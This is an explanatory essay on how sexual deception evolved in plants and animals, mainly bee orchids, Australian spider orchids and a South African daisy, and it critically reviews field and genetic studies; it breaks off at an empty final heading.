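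Even if the preference came first, the chuck exploits a bias without clearly deceiving anyone. It doesn't imitate food or shelter, and a female that follows it finds a male of her own species. She may even benefit, since according to *The mystery of language evolution*, a low-pitched chuck is a sign of a large male, and larger males fertilise more eggs. Chucks also put the male at risk, because they attract frog-eating bats.

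### From a trap to an honest signal

The goodeids, a family of livebearing fish from central Mexico, provide better evidence of deception. Males of some species have a yellow band along the edge of the tail. When the tail moves, the band resembles a wriggling worm or a damselfly larva. Macías Garcia and Ramirez (2005), in *Evidence that sensory traps can evolve into honest signals*, estimated that the band evolved independently at least six times. They tested three species with a conspicuous band, one with a faint band and two with none.

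To measure attraction, they put a female in a tank with two males and recorded how long she spent near each in five minutes. If the males of her species had no proper band, the researchers painted one on with nail varnish. Females of all six species spent longer near the male with the conspicuous band. These included *Characodon audax*, which has no band and belongs to the earliest branch of the group, so Macías Garcia and Ramirez concluded that the preference is older than the band.

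To measure feeding, the researchers kept fish without food for a day and then showed them two live fish in small boxes, with only the tails sticking out. A motor rocked the boxes to move the tails. Fish from species without a conspicuous band bit at the yellow-banded tail. *C. audax* even went for a yellow-banded tail before a real damselfly larva as long as the band, which suggests that the band is a supernormal stimulus. Fish from the three species with conspicuous bands bit little or not at all, yet their females still preferred males with the band.

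Macías Garcia and Ramirez inferred that these females had come to separate the two responses, so they could resist the trap without missing meals and still use the tail to choose a mate.

The separation seems incomplete. *Xenotoca variata*, which has a conspicuous band, ignored the bands of its own species but bit at the more conspicuous bands of others. In pilot trials, *Ameca splendens* often bit the band when a real larva was nearby. Both observations suggest that some of the feeding response survives but takes a stronger or additional stimulus to trigger. Males of the banded species also bit less than males of other species, so both sexes may have evolved to avoid wasted bites, rather than females evolving to resist courtship.

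The evidence for the order of events also has a weakness, because time spent near a male could reflect an interest in mating or in food. In the species that still bite the band, an apparent sexual preference may be the feeding response. A sensory trap should start this way, but the ambiguity means the experiment doesn't show that the ancestor had a separate sexual preference. The three species with conspicuous bands are also close relatives, so the decline in biting may have happened only once, possibly for some other reason.

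The claim that the band became honest rests on evidence that it burdens males. Among *A. splendens* kept in outdoor ponds, males had lost about 5 square millimetres of the band on average, while females had lost under 2 from the same part of the tail. When Macías Garcia and Ramirez clipped the tails of 12 males, those that regrew more tissue lost more weight. If only a healthy male can keep his band intact and bright, females can use it to judge his condition. But the researchers didn't show that healthier males have better bands, or that females who choose them have more or healthier offspring. A signal can burden every male without helping females identify the better ones. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, was suitably cautious, writing that the result raises the "intriguing possibility" that cheats can become honest.

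Sea lampreys seem to have reached a similar result while keeping their original response. Males attract females with a compound that lamprey larvae also release. Females swimming upstream use the smell of larvae to find their way within spawning streams. Once they are ready to spawn, they avoid larvae with the help of a second compound, which larvae release in larger amounts than the attractant and males do not. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* describes stream experiments in which females that were still migrating did not distinguish between mixtures typical of larvae and of males. Females apparently start to discriminate only when they need to find a mate, so they can still follow the smell of larvae while migrating.

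### Inferring the responses of extinct ancestors

No one can run a choice test on an extinct frog or fish. Mizuno and Soma tried to work around this by combining a hunger test, a comparison of species and a family tree in one study of estrildid finches, a family of mostly seed-eating birds. About a quarter of these birds have white dots on their plumage, but the family's common ancestor probably had none. Mizuno and Soma showed 95 birds of 12 species white dots and white stripes on paper and counted how often each bird looked at them.

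Hungry birds directed about 61.5 per cent of their looks at the dots, and fed birds about 56 per cent. Only the figure for hungry birds differed significantly from an even split, which Mizuno and Soma took as a sign that the preference comes from foraging. But the two estimates overlap widely, and the birds were always hungry on the first day and fed on the second, so they may have lost interest in the dots. Even a clear effect of hunger would link the preference to feeding only in living birds, and a recently evolved preference could produce the same effect.

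The preference did not differ detectably between species with and without dotted plumage, as expected if it is older than the plumage. However, some species were represented by only one or two birds. The estimate for the common ancestor was 62 per cent, almost the same as the average for the living birds. This estimate adds little, because a reconstruction based on living species that do not clearly differ is almost bound to give their average. A tree can show which of two changes came first only if a surviving lineage split off between them and researchers have tested enough species to find it.

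Related species may also share a response that they didn't inherit from a common ancestor. Mizuno and Soma acknowledge that they couldn't control for what the finches had seen before, including the round seeds they ate. If the finches had all learned to look for seeds, they might all look at dots, whatever their ancestors did. Raising some finches on food that looks nothing like seeds would help to distinguish a learned preference from an inherited one.

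## Bee orchids and the scents that male insects take for a mate

Male bees must have responded to the scent of female bees before any flower could benefit from imitating it. The order of events is therefore easier to establish for bee orchids than for the túngara frog's chuck. Many solitary bees and some flies use waxy compounds called alkenes as sex pheromones, the scents that attract a mate. The bee orchids (*Ophrys*), whose flowers produce the same compounds, are much younger than the bees. In *Genome of the early spider-orchid Ophrys sphegodes provides insights into sexual deception*, Russo, Alessandrini and colleagues (2024) put the origin of the living species at about 4.9 million years ago. Males of a given bee species may have come to prefer their females' exact blend more recently, but they would still have done so because the females produced it. The remaining question is how a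 plant came to smell like a female bee.

### A scent that flowers and females share

Bee orchids (*Ophrys*) grow in Europe and around the Mediterranean and offer insects no food. Their scent attracts a male bee from a distance. He lands on the flower's lip, an enlarged petal with the colour, shape and hairiness of a female's body, and tries to mate with it, which biologists call pseudocopulation. Packets of pollen stick to his head or, in some species, to the tip of his abdomen, and he delivers them if he tries to mate with another flower. Each orchid species usually attracts males of only one or a few insect species.

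Naturalists took a long time to accept that orchids deceive insects. Christian Konrad Sprengel proposed the idea in 1793, after finding that several species had no nectar. Schiestl (2005) recounts in *On the success of a swindle* that Charles Darwin confirmed the lack of nectar but found it "utterly incredible" that bees would keep visiting such flowers. In the early twentieth century Pouyanne, who studied *Ophrys*, and Edith Coleman, who studied Australian orchids, independently discovered that some of the visitors were males trying to mate.

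The chemistry took longer still to work out, because *Ophrys* flowers give off more than a hundred compounds and early comparisons with female bees found no clear match. Some researchers thought the flowers produced only second-rate attractants. In 1999 Florian Schiestl, Manfred Ayasse, Hannes Paulus and colleagues used the male's antenna to detect which compounds mattered. Paulus (2019) describes the work in *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*. The team separated the scents of the early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, and females of its pollinator, the mining bee *Andrena nigroaenea*, into single compounds, and recorded which ones produced an electrical response in a male's antenna. The antennae responded to 16 compounds present in both scents. When the researchers offered males in the field a mixture of these 16, the males made copulation movements.

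Schiestl, Ayasse and Paulus (2000), in *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, narrowed down which of the shared compounds attract males. Most were alkanes, which are carbon chains with only single bonds, and alkenes, which have one double bond in the chain. Males approached and pounced on dummies scented with synthetic alkenes more often than on odourless ones. Alkanes alone had no such effect, but dummies scented with both were the most attractive. The orchid's leaves contained mostly the same compounds as its flowers, in different proportions. Males don't try to mate with the leaves, so the plant presumably first made these compounds for some other reason.

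The position of the double bond also matters. Sedeek, Qi and colleagues report in *Transcriptome and Proteome Data Reveal Candidate Genes for Pollinator Attraction* (2013) that *O. sphegodes* produces mainly alkenes with the double bond at the ninth or twelfth carbon. Its close relative *O. exaltata* produces high levels of alkenes with the bond at the seventh carbon and attracts a different bee, *Colletes cunicularius*.

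### From wax to false females

Plants and insects both have a coat of wax that slows water loss and contains alkanes and alkenes. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, asked whether *Ophrys* evolved the ability to make alkenes itself or inherited it. They rinsed the lips of flowers from 20 orchid species in a solvent, measured the compounds that came off, and mapped the results onto a family tree based on DNA.

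Schiestl and Cozzolino found alkenes in 18 of the 20 species, although some had only traces. In the simplest history, the common ancestor made alkenes and two species later lost them. One weakness is that they rooted the tree with a distant relative, the South African orchid *Disa bivalvata*, which also deceives males sexually. Its lip carried about eight times as much alkene as the lip of any other species. Its alkenes may therefore have evolved for the same purpose, separately from those of *Ophrys*. But the conclusion would probably hold without this species, since 17 of the other 19 make alkenes too.

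The ability to make alkenes is thus a *preadaptation*, an existing trait that later took on a new function. Schiestl and Cozzolino then compared species with different pollinators. The four European species pollinated mainly by male bees produced significantly more alkenes, and a greater variety of them, than the rest. The table shows these four, the highest alkene producer among the other European species, and two close relatives that are pollinated differently.

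| Orchid | Main pollinators | Alkenes per flower lip (nanograms) | Number of different alkenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Serapias cordigera* | Male bees | 2,541 | 11 |
| *Serapias lingua* | Male bees | 1,004 | 11 |
| *Ophrys sphegodes* | Male bees | 380 | 11 |
| *Anacamptis papilionacea* | Male bees | 241 | 14 |
| *Neotinea ustulata* | Flies | 46 | 5 |
| *Anacamptis morio* | Female bees | 11 | 3 |
| *Serapias parviflora* | None (self-pollinating) | 11 | 4 |

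The group has only four species. The statistical test treats every species as independent, but *Ophrys*, *Serapias* and *Anacamptis* are probably close relatives and could have inherited high production from a single ancestor. The greater variety may also be partly an artefact, because rare ingredients are easier to detect in a larger sample.

Comparisons within a genus are more convincing. *Serapias parviflora* pollinates itself, so it doesn't need to attract bees. Its lip carries roughly a hundredth as much alkene as that of *S. lingua*, but nearly a fifth as much alkane. Its smaller flowers would reduce both, so they explain only part of the difference in alkenes. *Anacamptis morio* has about 70 per cent of the alkanes of *A. papilionacea* but only 4 per cent of the alkenes. In both genera, the species that male bees don't pollinate is especially low in alkenes, as one would expect if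 alkenes attract the bees.

Schiestl and Cozzolino propose that the ancestral flower had small amounts of alkenes in its wax. These alkenes hardly evaporate, so a male bee would notice them only if the flower made a lot. Plants that made more would have attracted more males and left more offspring. Changes in where the plant's enzymes placed the double bond would then have brought some blends closer to those of local females, and males would have favoured those plants. The shape, colour and hairs of the lip also came to resemble a female. Every step uses compounds and enzymes the plant already has, and none requires a large change.

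The reason the ancestor made alkenes is less clear. The wax layer keeps water in, but alkenes lower its melting point and make it more permeable, so they are unlikely to have evolved for waterproofing. They may be a by-product of making other waxes, or they may affect the insects that eat the plant. The proposed path requires only that the ancestor already made them.

The order of the later steps is also uncertain, because the family tree doesn't firmly establish how *Ophrys*, *Serapias* and *Anacamptis* are related. High scent production may have evolved within *Ophrys* or in an ancestor it shares with *Serapias*. If it evolved in the shared ancestor, the strong scent came before the insect-like lip, and Schiestl and Cozzolino suggest that the lip would then be the innovation that made sexual deception possible.

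The mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, attracts males of a scoliid wasp with oxo- and hydroxy acids rather than alkenes. It still makes alkenes, even in its buds and pollen packets, so finding alkenes in an orchid doesn't show that they attract the males. According to Russo and colleagues, wasps probably pollinated the earliest branch of *Ophrys* too, and two lineages later switched separately to *Andrena* bees. Alkenes may therefore have become the main attractant only in some lineages, well after sexual deception began.

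### Extra copies of the genes

*Ophrys* may have co-opted its wax chemistry, and its genes might show how. Russo and colleagues sequenced the genome of *O. sphegodes* and looked for the genes involved in making these compounds. They compared it mainly with *Platanthera*, the closest relative with a sequenced genome.

Enzymes called SADs insert the double bond. *Platanthera* has one copy of each of the two types of SAD gene that Russo and colleagues link to the scent. *O. sphegodes* has four copies of one type side by side on a chromosome, though one no longer works. It also has several copies of the other type, most of them apparently broken. *O. exaltata* uses working copies of that second type, which probably helps explain why the two orchids place the double bond differently and attract different bees. Another SAD gene, which does routine work in the cell, exists in a single copy. Genes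 in two other families that may contribute to the scent have also multiplied. In one family, 15 genes in *O. sphegodes* correspond to a single gene in *Platanthera*.

Gene duplication makes co-option easier because one copy can keep its original function while another changes. Extra copies may also produce more of the enzyme. Both possibilities fit the path Schiestl and Cozzolino proposed.

It is uncertain when the genes were duplicated. *Ophrys* and *Platanthera* separated about 22 million years ago, long before the living *Ophrys* species arose, so some of the duplications may be older than sexual deception. Genomes of *Serapias* and *Anacamptis* would help to date them. Duplication is common throughout the *Ophrys* genome. Russo and colleagues found 3,712 gene families that had grown, more than in any other orchid examined so far, and most of these families presumably have no role in attracting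 bees. The genomic region that differs most among four closely related *Ophrys* species contains none of the known scent genes.

### Two possible starting points

Male bees must have had another reason to come near the flowers before the scent was good enough to deceive them. They may have come because of *food deception*, in which a flower looks or smells as if it offers food but gives none, or they may have been sleeping in the flowers.

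The main argument for food deception is how common it is. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* estimates that there are 6,500 to 8,000 species of deceptive orchids and describes most of them as food deceivers. Sexual deception is known from at least 22 genera. At least six of the species that Schiestl and Cozzolino sampled practise food deception, including *Anacamptis morio*. Its relative *A. papilionacea* may be a partial step towards sexual deception. It has no nectar and is possibly a food deceiver, but it produces plenty of alkenes and is pollinated mainly by patrolling male bees.

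Food deception attracts many females, and a female bee has no reason to prefer a flower that smells more like another female. Selection can favour the scent only if a fair share of the visitors are already male. Flowers that males sleep in meet this condition. Most *Serapias* orchids, and the *Oncocyclus* irises of the Near East, have dark, tunnel-shaped flowers in which solitary male bees spend the night. Biologists call this shelter mimicry, although the bee does get a real shelter. *Pollination mechanism in Serapias with no pollinaria reconfiguration* treats the shelter as a reward, and describes insects that stay the night and then leave without visiting another flower on the same stem.

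One species in each group uses sexual deception. Males of the small carpenter bee *Ceratina cucurbitina* try to mate with a tongue-like bump inside the flower of *Serapias lingua*. Males of a larger carpenter bee, *Xylocopa valga*, do the same with the short, velvety petals of *Iris paradoxa*. *Plants, Pollinators and Pheromones* lists the iris among the first confirmed cases of sexual deception outside the orchid family. Family trees of both groups indicate that their ancestors provided shelter and that sexual deception came later. Males already slept in flowers that gave off alkanes and alkenes, so a stronger scent and a suitable structure to grasp may have been enough for the deception to evolve.

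This is good evidence that shelter can lead to sexual deception, but weaker evidence that it did so in *Ophrys*. On the *Ophrys* family tree, the ancestral condition is sexual deception, and the one known change was from deception to shelter, in *Ophrys helenae*, a rare species of Albania and northern Greece. Male long-horned bees sleep in its flowers and don't try to mate with them, though its scent is still rich in alkenes. Changes can evidently happen in both directions, which makes it harder to infer the starting point from living species.

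The chemical evidence isn't entirely consistent either. Measurements across the irises, *Serapias* and *Ophrys* suggest that sexual deceivers have a higher ratio of alkenes to alkanes than flowers that provide shelter. But in Schiestl and Cozzolino's data, alkenes made up 68 per cent of the mixture in *Serapias cordigera*, which shelters bees, and 55 per cent in *S. lingua*, which deceives them sexually. The figure for *S. cordigera* comes from a single plant, so it may be unrepresentative.

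Food deception remains a plausible origin for sexual deception in *Ophrys* because it is so widespread among the genus's relatives. Observed transitions support an origin in shelter, which would also explain why males were at the flowers. One might also have followed the other. Researchers can also study the transition in living flowers that combine food and sexual signals.

### Whether better delivery makes the change worthwhile

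A plant that attracts only the males of one bee species gives up many possible visitors, but it might still benefit if those males deliver pollen more reliably. One measure of this is pollination efficiency, the number of flowers that receive pollen divided by the number that have pollen removed. Orchids that reward their visitors are the most efficient, and sexual deceivers do about as well, but food deceivers do significantly worse. Food deceivers also share their pollinators with more plant species, so more of their pollen probably ends up on flowers of other species. In *Sex, lies and orchids*, Leybold-Johnson quotes Schiestl giving much the same explanation, that pollen is more likely to reach another plant of the same species when there are only a few kinds of pollinator.

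This matters especially to orchids because they pack their pollen into a few packets, so a single insect can carry off most of a flower's pollen. Male bees also tend to fly further between visits than females collecting food, which reduces inbreeding. Gene flow between populations is higher in both food-deceptive and sexually deceptive orchids than in rewarding ones, so a plant that changed from one kind of deception to the other would probably keep that advantage.

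A sexual deceiver can be more efficient than a food deceiver and still set fewer fruits. Suppose that insects take pollen from 40 of every 100 flowers of a food deceiver and pollinate 12, an efficiency of 30 per cent. If they take pollen from only 10 of every 100 flowers of a sexual deceiver and pollinate 6, its efficiency is 60 per cent, but it sets half as many fruits. *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*, a survey of *Ophrys*, describes pseudocopulation as considerably less successful than falsely promising nectar, and far less successful than providing it. This is consistent with the efficiency figures if visits are rare, as they are in *O. sphegodes*.

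Orchids can survive on rare visits because one visit can produce an enormous number of seeds. Paulus reports about 120,000 seeds in a successful fruit of *O. speculum*. Efficient pollen delivery may also let a plant make fewer flowers. Scopece, Schiestl and Cozzolino (2015), in *Pollen transfer efficiency and its effect on inflorescence size*, link efficiency to the number of flowers and suggest that limiting water loss could help explain why sexual deceivers are common in dry Mediterranean habitats.

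Better pollen delivery is a plausible advantage, but comparisons between living species can't show that it drove the change. Selection would have acted on differences between plants in the same population, where a plant with more visits but worse delivery might have left more offspring. *O. helenae* suggests that specialising on one pollinator isn't always best. Its ancestors may have lost reliable access to their pollinator, and a shelter open to several bee species would then have been an improvement.

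### An attractant with no known earlier use

*Chiloglottis trapeziformis*, an Australian orchid, is harder to explain as co-option. Schiestl, Peakall and colleagues (2003) showed in *The Chemistry of Sexual Deception in an Orchid-Wasp Pollination System* that it attracts males of the wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides* with a single compound, chiloglottone, which female wasps also release to attract males. Schiestl's 2005 review describes chiloglottone as belonging to a previously unknown class of natural products, so it wasn't a familiar plant wax put to a new use.

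The male wasps' bias was old, since they needed it to find females, but the compound may have been new to plants. The evidence that it was new is weaker than the evidence for the bias, because a rare compound can go unnoticed in plants that nobody has tested for it. The orchid's ancestors may have made traces of it, or similar compounds for another purpose.

Selection can't increase the amount of a compound that no plant in the population makes. Perhaps a chance mutation changed an existing enzyme so that it produced a little chiloglottone, and the male wasps were sensitive enough to respond. Selection would then mainly have had to increase the amount. This is conjecture, but it suggests how a flower that relies on one unusual compound may differ from *Ophrys*, in which selection can gradually improve a mixture that is already roughly right.

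Selection seems to have greatly increased the amount of attractant the orchid produces. A *C. trapeziformis* flower is larger than a female wasp and can produce up to 100 times as much of it. Schiestl interprets this as a supernormal stimulus, but the amount alone doesn't show that males prefer a stronger scent. A stronger scent might simply reach males further away.

Bees and wasps are the usual victims of sexual deception, perhaps because something in the males' behaviour makes them particularly useful to a plant. Schiestl argues that chemistry probably isn't the constraint, since orchids imitate compounds as varied as alkene mixtures, unusual acids and chiloglottone.

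### What deceived males learn and lose

Males learn to avoid individual flowers rather than orchids in general. Paulus and colleagues put a potted *Ophrys* plant where about a dozen male long-horned bees were looking for females. Nearly all soon tried to mate with its flowers, but they stopped landing within 15 to 30 minutes. When the researchers substituted a new plant of the same species, landings rose sharply again and then fell to zero. They could repeat this two or three times before the males lost interest completely. Males mostly ignored a plant they had seen before, although it still attracted males elsewhere that had never met an orchid.

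The males might have been avoiding scent marks left by earlier visitors. To test this, the researchers cut flowers in half lengthwise and presented one half of each. Once the males stopped landing, the researchers swapped in the unused halves, and the males still stayed away. Halves from a different plant attracted them at once. The males had evidently learned to recognise something about the flowers themselves.

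Males vary in the cues they recognise. The lip of *Ophrys heldreichii*, which long-horned bees pollinate in Crete, has a complicated pattern that is nearly identical on flowers of the same plant but differs between plants. *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* suggests that visual patterns matter more to these bees than to *Andrena nigroaenea*, which relies more on scent. *Generalization Mediates Sensitivity to Complex Odor Features in the Honeybee* describes how a male learns to avoid one ratio of compounds but doesn't extend this to other ratios of the same compounds.

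The limitation benefits the orchid. *Evolution of reproductive strategies in the sexually deceptive orchid Ophrys sphegodes* (2000) reports that flowers at different heights on a stem differ in scent, and that 67 per cent of males that had visited one flower returned to visit a second on the same stem. This rarely leads to self-pollination, because the pollen packet must first bend into position on the bee, and the bee has usually left the plant by then. Scent differs even more between plants, so a male that has learned to avoid one plant can still be fooled by the next.

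Selection could maintain this variety if males learn to avoid common scents sooner than rare ones, which would give plants with unusual scents an advantage. But flowers can't vary in every scent compound and still pass for females. In *O. sphegodes*, the compounds that a male's antenna detects vary less between flowers than those it doesn't, presumably because males have selected for the right blend.

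Science News' *Phew! Orchid perfume turns revolting* reports that after pollination, an *O. sphegodes* flower makes somewhat less scent overall but more farnesyl hexanoate, which repels males. Female bees secrete the same substance and line their nests with it, so a male may take the smell as a sign that a female has already mated. If so, the flower that exploited his mating response to attract him exploits a second response to repel him once it is pollinated.

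Males probably didn't evolve this kind of learning to deal with orchids, since male sweat bees also learn the scents of females that have rejected them and don't try those females again. The learning lets a male avoid repeating a mistake without becoming less responsive to females in general. It also benefits the orchid, because a male that leaves one plant and is fooled by another carries pollen between them.

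Paulus notes that males usually transfer no sperm when they try to copulate with a flower, so a single mistake mainly wastes a male's time and energy, and his threshold for responding should stay low. But when Paulus offered male scoliid wasps a choice between unmated females and flowers of *O. speculum*, they found the two about equally attractive. Where flowers are common and females scarce, males could therefore waste much of their searching time on flowers, and some females might have to wait longer for a mate.

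## Flowers between feeding and mating: a spider orchid and a daisy

A bee orchid's deception depends on both its scent and its lip. A plant is very unlikely to gain both at once through chance mutations. If they arose one at a time, the first had to help the plant, or at least do it no harm, before the second existed. But a scent that draws males to a flower they can't mate with seems of little use.

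In *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour*, Phillips, Bohman and colleagues (2023) consider it plausible that flowers switching pollinators pass through a stage in which they attract both the old pollinators and the new ones. But features that suit one kind of visitor may put off the other, so a flower in between may suit neither well. An Australian orchid and a South African daisy combine food with sexual attraction, so researchers can use them to test how well such a flower works.

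### A scent that leads males to food

*Caladenia robinsonii* is an endangered spider orchid with one remaining natural site, on the edge of Melbourne. Its narrow sepals end in swollen glands called clubs, which stand well away from the lip. The species belongs to a group of orchids that sexually attract male thynnine wasps. The flightless female wasps climb to a prominent spot and release a pheromone, and the winged males compete to reach them. During a conservation survey, Phillips and colleagues noticed that some males seemed to be feeding at the flowers, and that some flowers had visible nectar.

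Researchers carried potted plants into reserves where the wasp is common and the orchid doesn't grow. Males soon arrived, zigzagging like insects following a scent. The team recorded 327 responses at 17 intact flowers. In all, 155 wasps attempted copulation, nearly always with a club, and 71 tried to feed from the lip. To move pollen, a wasp has to touch the column, which carries the orchid's pollen and stigma. Wasps touched the column 22 times, including 21 times during feeding and never during attempted copulation.

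Of the wasps that landed, 57 per cent attempted copulation and 27 per cent tried to feed. Of all the wasps that responded, including those that never landed, the averages per flower were 46 and 20 per cent, and only 7 per cent touched the column.

A feeding wasp walks along the lip towards the column until his weight tips the hinged lip and briefly traps him against the stigma. As he struggles free, pollen sticks to his back. Mating attempts at the clubs don't have this effect because the clubs are too far from the column.

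The scent that attracts the wasps comes only from the clubs. Phillips and colleagues cut flowers into pieces and found that the column, lip and remaining parts attracted no wasps. When they added the clubs, 241 wasps came. They also set out 30 flowers without clubs alongside one intact flower. Over six repeats, the intact flower drew 78 responses and the group of 30 drew seven. Food alone therefore attracts hardly any of the orchid's pollinators, although the lips do carry sucrose. They averaged 219 micrograms, near the low end for orchids that reward insects with nectar.

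Phillips and colleagues describe the males as switching from sexual behaviour to feeding, but males don't have to attempt copulation before they feed. Of 40 feeding wasps whose actions the team recorded in order, 17 never attempted copulation, 12 attempted it before feeding and 11 afterwards. The scent only has to bring a male close enough to find the sugar. An imitation of the female's pheromone might do that long before it was good enough to make him try to mate.

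Other insects make similar switches. In 1961 Bertil Kullenberg reported that male bees lured to *Ophrys* flowers would start to feed if someone had added sugar solution. Thynnine wasps may switch especially readily, because a successful male normally carries the female to a source of food while they mate.

### Moving the scent to the lip

In most sexually deceptive orchids the scent comes from the lip. If a flower like *C. robinsonii* evolved to release its scent there, the change might do harm at first by distracting males from the food. To test this, the researchers cut off the three clubs and pinned them underneath the lip. They compared these flowers with others that kept their clubs and had only a small cut in one sepal.

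Attempted copulation almost stopped because the wasps could no longer reach the clubs, and the median share of responding wasps that attempted it fell from 44 per cent to zero. The median share that fed was 22 per cent, compared with 27 per cent at the intact flowers, and the share that touched the column was zero, compared with 7 per cent. The differences in feeding and in touching the column were not statistically significant.

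Phillips and colleagues conclude that releasing scent from the lip might neither help nor hinder pollination by the present wasp. The feeding result supports this fairly well, but the pollination result is much weaker, because the experiment used six pairs of flowers and wasps touch the column so rarely that a large drop could easily have gone undetected. The result may also differ between pollinators. In *C. pectinata*, another spider orchid, moving the clubs under the lip made males significantly more likely to attempt copulation with the lip. With such a pollinator, selection could favour a lip that looks and feels more like a female.

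### A step towards sexual deception or away from it

The team also watched four other spider orchids from different branches of the genus, all of which attract male thynnine wasps sexually.

| Orchid | Wasps responding | Attempted copulation | Tried to feed | Touched the column | Touched it while mating / feeding | Sugar on lip (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. robinsonii* | 327 | 155 | 71 | 22 | 0 / 21 | about 220 |
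| *C. procera* | 324 | 71 | 6 | 20 | 0 / 6 | 8 |
| *C. infundibularis* | 172 | 88 | 2 | 2 | 0 / 2 | none found |
| *C. attingens* | 156 | 82 | 0 | 24 | 24 / 0 | none found |
| *C. crebra* | 113 | 46 | 0 | 10 | 9 / 0 | none found |

*C. attingens* and *C. crebra* use the familiar kind of sexual deception, in which males touch the column while grappling with the lip. Phillips and colleagues group *C. procera* and *C. infundibularis* with *C. robinsonii*. The evidence for this grouping is thin, because only two wasps touched the column of *C. infundibularis*, and 14 of the 20 that touched the column of *C. procera* showed no visible feeding or mating behaviour at the time.

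In the two orchids where males mate with the lip, 15 and 9 per cent of responding wasps touched the column, compared with 7 per cent or less in the others. Mating with the lip may therefore move pollen more reliably, in which case selection could favour completing the deception. But the five orchids differ in other ways and attract different wasps, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Phillips and colleagues think that the ancestor of *Caladenia* almost certainly practised food deception. Sexual deception in the genus therefore probably began with flowers that insects visited to feed. *C. robinsonii* may not preserve that stage, though. Its close relatives are sexual deceivers that exploit closely related wasps, so it may have inherited the sexual scent and added the sugar later. The researchers suggest that the combination could be a stable strategy, since they found it in three separate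 groups. It could still have been a stage in other lineages. Testing this would require mapping scent, sugar and the wasps' behaviour onto a family tree of many more species.

Other members of the genus may be closer to the starting point of sexual deception. Some spider orchids with no known sexual attraction rely mainly on males of one or two thynnine wasp species, which come to feed on the 3 to 32 micrograms of sugar on the flower's lip. The flowers already suit the males' size and behaviour. A mutation in one or a few genes might give such an orchid a partly effective sexual scent, which would attract the same males more reliably. If sexual deception in bee orchids began as food deception, many of the early visitors would probably have been female. The spider orchids avoid this problem because they already rely mainly on males.

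### False flies on a daisy

The daisy *Gorteria diffusa* grows in Namaqualand, a dry region of South Africa. It has at least 15 floral forms, most of them with dark spots at the base of the petals, which are really small individual flowers. The forms began to diverge between about 0.6 and 2.2 million years ago. The bee fly *Megapalpus capensis* is the main pollinator of all of them. In some forms, the spots make a flat ring that guides insects to the nectar. In others, one to four separate, raised spots each look like a small dark fly at rest, and male flies try to mate with them. Every form still offers nectar to both male and female flies.

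Kellenberger, Ponraj and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple gene co-options underlie the rapid evolution of sexually deceptive flowers*, looked for the genes behind the false flies. They measured gene activity in developing petals of Springbok, a highly deceptive form with both spotted and plain petals on the same head. They also examined spotted petals of Naries, a form with a simple ring. They found three sets of genes that seem to have been active elsewhere in the plant before the daisy co-opted them for its spots.

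The first set affects colour. The spots contain reddish-purple pigments that turn bluer when they bind iron. In spotted petals, several genes that normally manage the plant's iron supply change their activity. Spotted and plain petals contain about the same amount of iron overall, but in spotted petals the concentration at the base is nearly seven times that at the tip. The bluish pigment lies over the petal's yellow and orange, producing a greenish black like the body of the fly.

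A root-hair gene, *GdEXPA7*, affects the texture of the spots. Its protein loosens cell walls so that cells can expand. The gene is very active in Springbok's spots, where groups of cells swell into tongue-shaped bumps called papillae. It is almost inactive in plain petals and in the flat spots of Naries. To check where the gene normally works, the researchers joined its control region to a gene for a fluorescent protein and inserted both into thale cress, a common laboratory plant, whose developing root hairs then glowed.

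Where the spots form depends on *GdSPL1*, a gene that appears to help control when a plant starts to flower. In Springbok, it is active in the first few petals to form, and these develop spots. A short RNA molecule called miR156 then silences it, and later petals stay plain. Each petal forms about 132 degrees around the head from the one before, so the spotted petals aren't next to each other and the spots look like separate flies. In Naries, the gene is active in all the petals, so the spots form a complete ring.

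Most of this evidence shows that the genes are active where and when the spots form. Kellenberger and colleagues didn't switch the genes off in the daisy to see whether the spots changed, so the links between genes and spots are well supported but not proven.

Forms with more of these features deceive males more strongly. All the spotted forms have the fly-like colour. Those with neither papillae nor separate spots don't deceive males, those with one of the two deceive them weakly, and the highly deceptive forms have both.

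### What each feature adds

In *The role of pollinators in generating and maintaining floral polymorphism*, de Jager (2013) added features to artificial flowers to test which ones the flies respond to, since a comparison of living forms doesn't show this. De Jager caught flies at a site where *G. diffusa* doesn't grow and released them one at a time into a cage with two orange paper discs. The discs differed in a single feature of the spot, and de Jager recorded which one each fly visited.

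Females preferred a disc with a plain black spot to one without. Males preferred a shiny spot to a matt one, a raised spot to a flat one, and a cast of a real petal with papillae to a cast of a plain petal. White, ultraviolet-reflecting highlights made the cast even more attractive to males. Females showed no preference for most of these additions and avoided the highlights.

These results make it plausible that the deception evolved in steps, each useful to the flower. A plain dark spot attracts females that come to feed, so it could have spread before the flower deceived any flies. Each later addition attracts more males, even without the rest of the false fly. According to Science News' *Dastardly daisies*, a male will land on a flat dot or the back of another male, but he usually notices the mistake and leaves. He stays on the raised spots of the most deceptive forms, twisting and arching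 his abdomen, and picks up more pollen.

The males' bias probably didn't arise because of this daisy. The caged flies came from a place without it, and Steven Johnson and Amots Dafni reported in 1998 that male bee flies in the Mediterranean showed mating behaviour towards simple black ink spots. A male that quickly investigates anything small and dark may find a female before his rivals do.

The daisy seems to deceive males by sight and touch, without copying the female's scent. An extract of the spotted petals, tested on its own, didn't attract males, while an extract of receptive female flies did. But when de Jager added the petal extract to the most elaborate artificial spot, males preferred it to the same spot without the extract, so scent may play some part once the visual signals are in place.

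The evidence for touch is also less direct than the evidence for sight. Males picked out the cast with papillae before they landed, so they must have seen a difference. None tried to copulate with any of the artificial spots, so the experiments show what attracts males to a spot but not what makes them try to mate with it.

Extra attention from males helps the plant only if it leads them to move more pollen. In 2010 Allan Ellis and Steven Johnson found that males looking for mates were several times as active as females and carried away significantly more pollen. In an earlier experiment with a deceptive form, removing the spots didn't reduce the number of fruits. So the spots probably help a plant mainly by spreading its pollen to other plants, rather than by increasing its own seed production.

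### The form that lost its false flies

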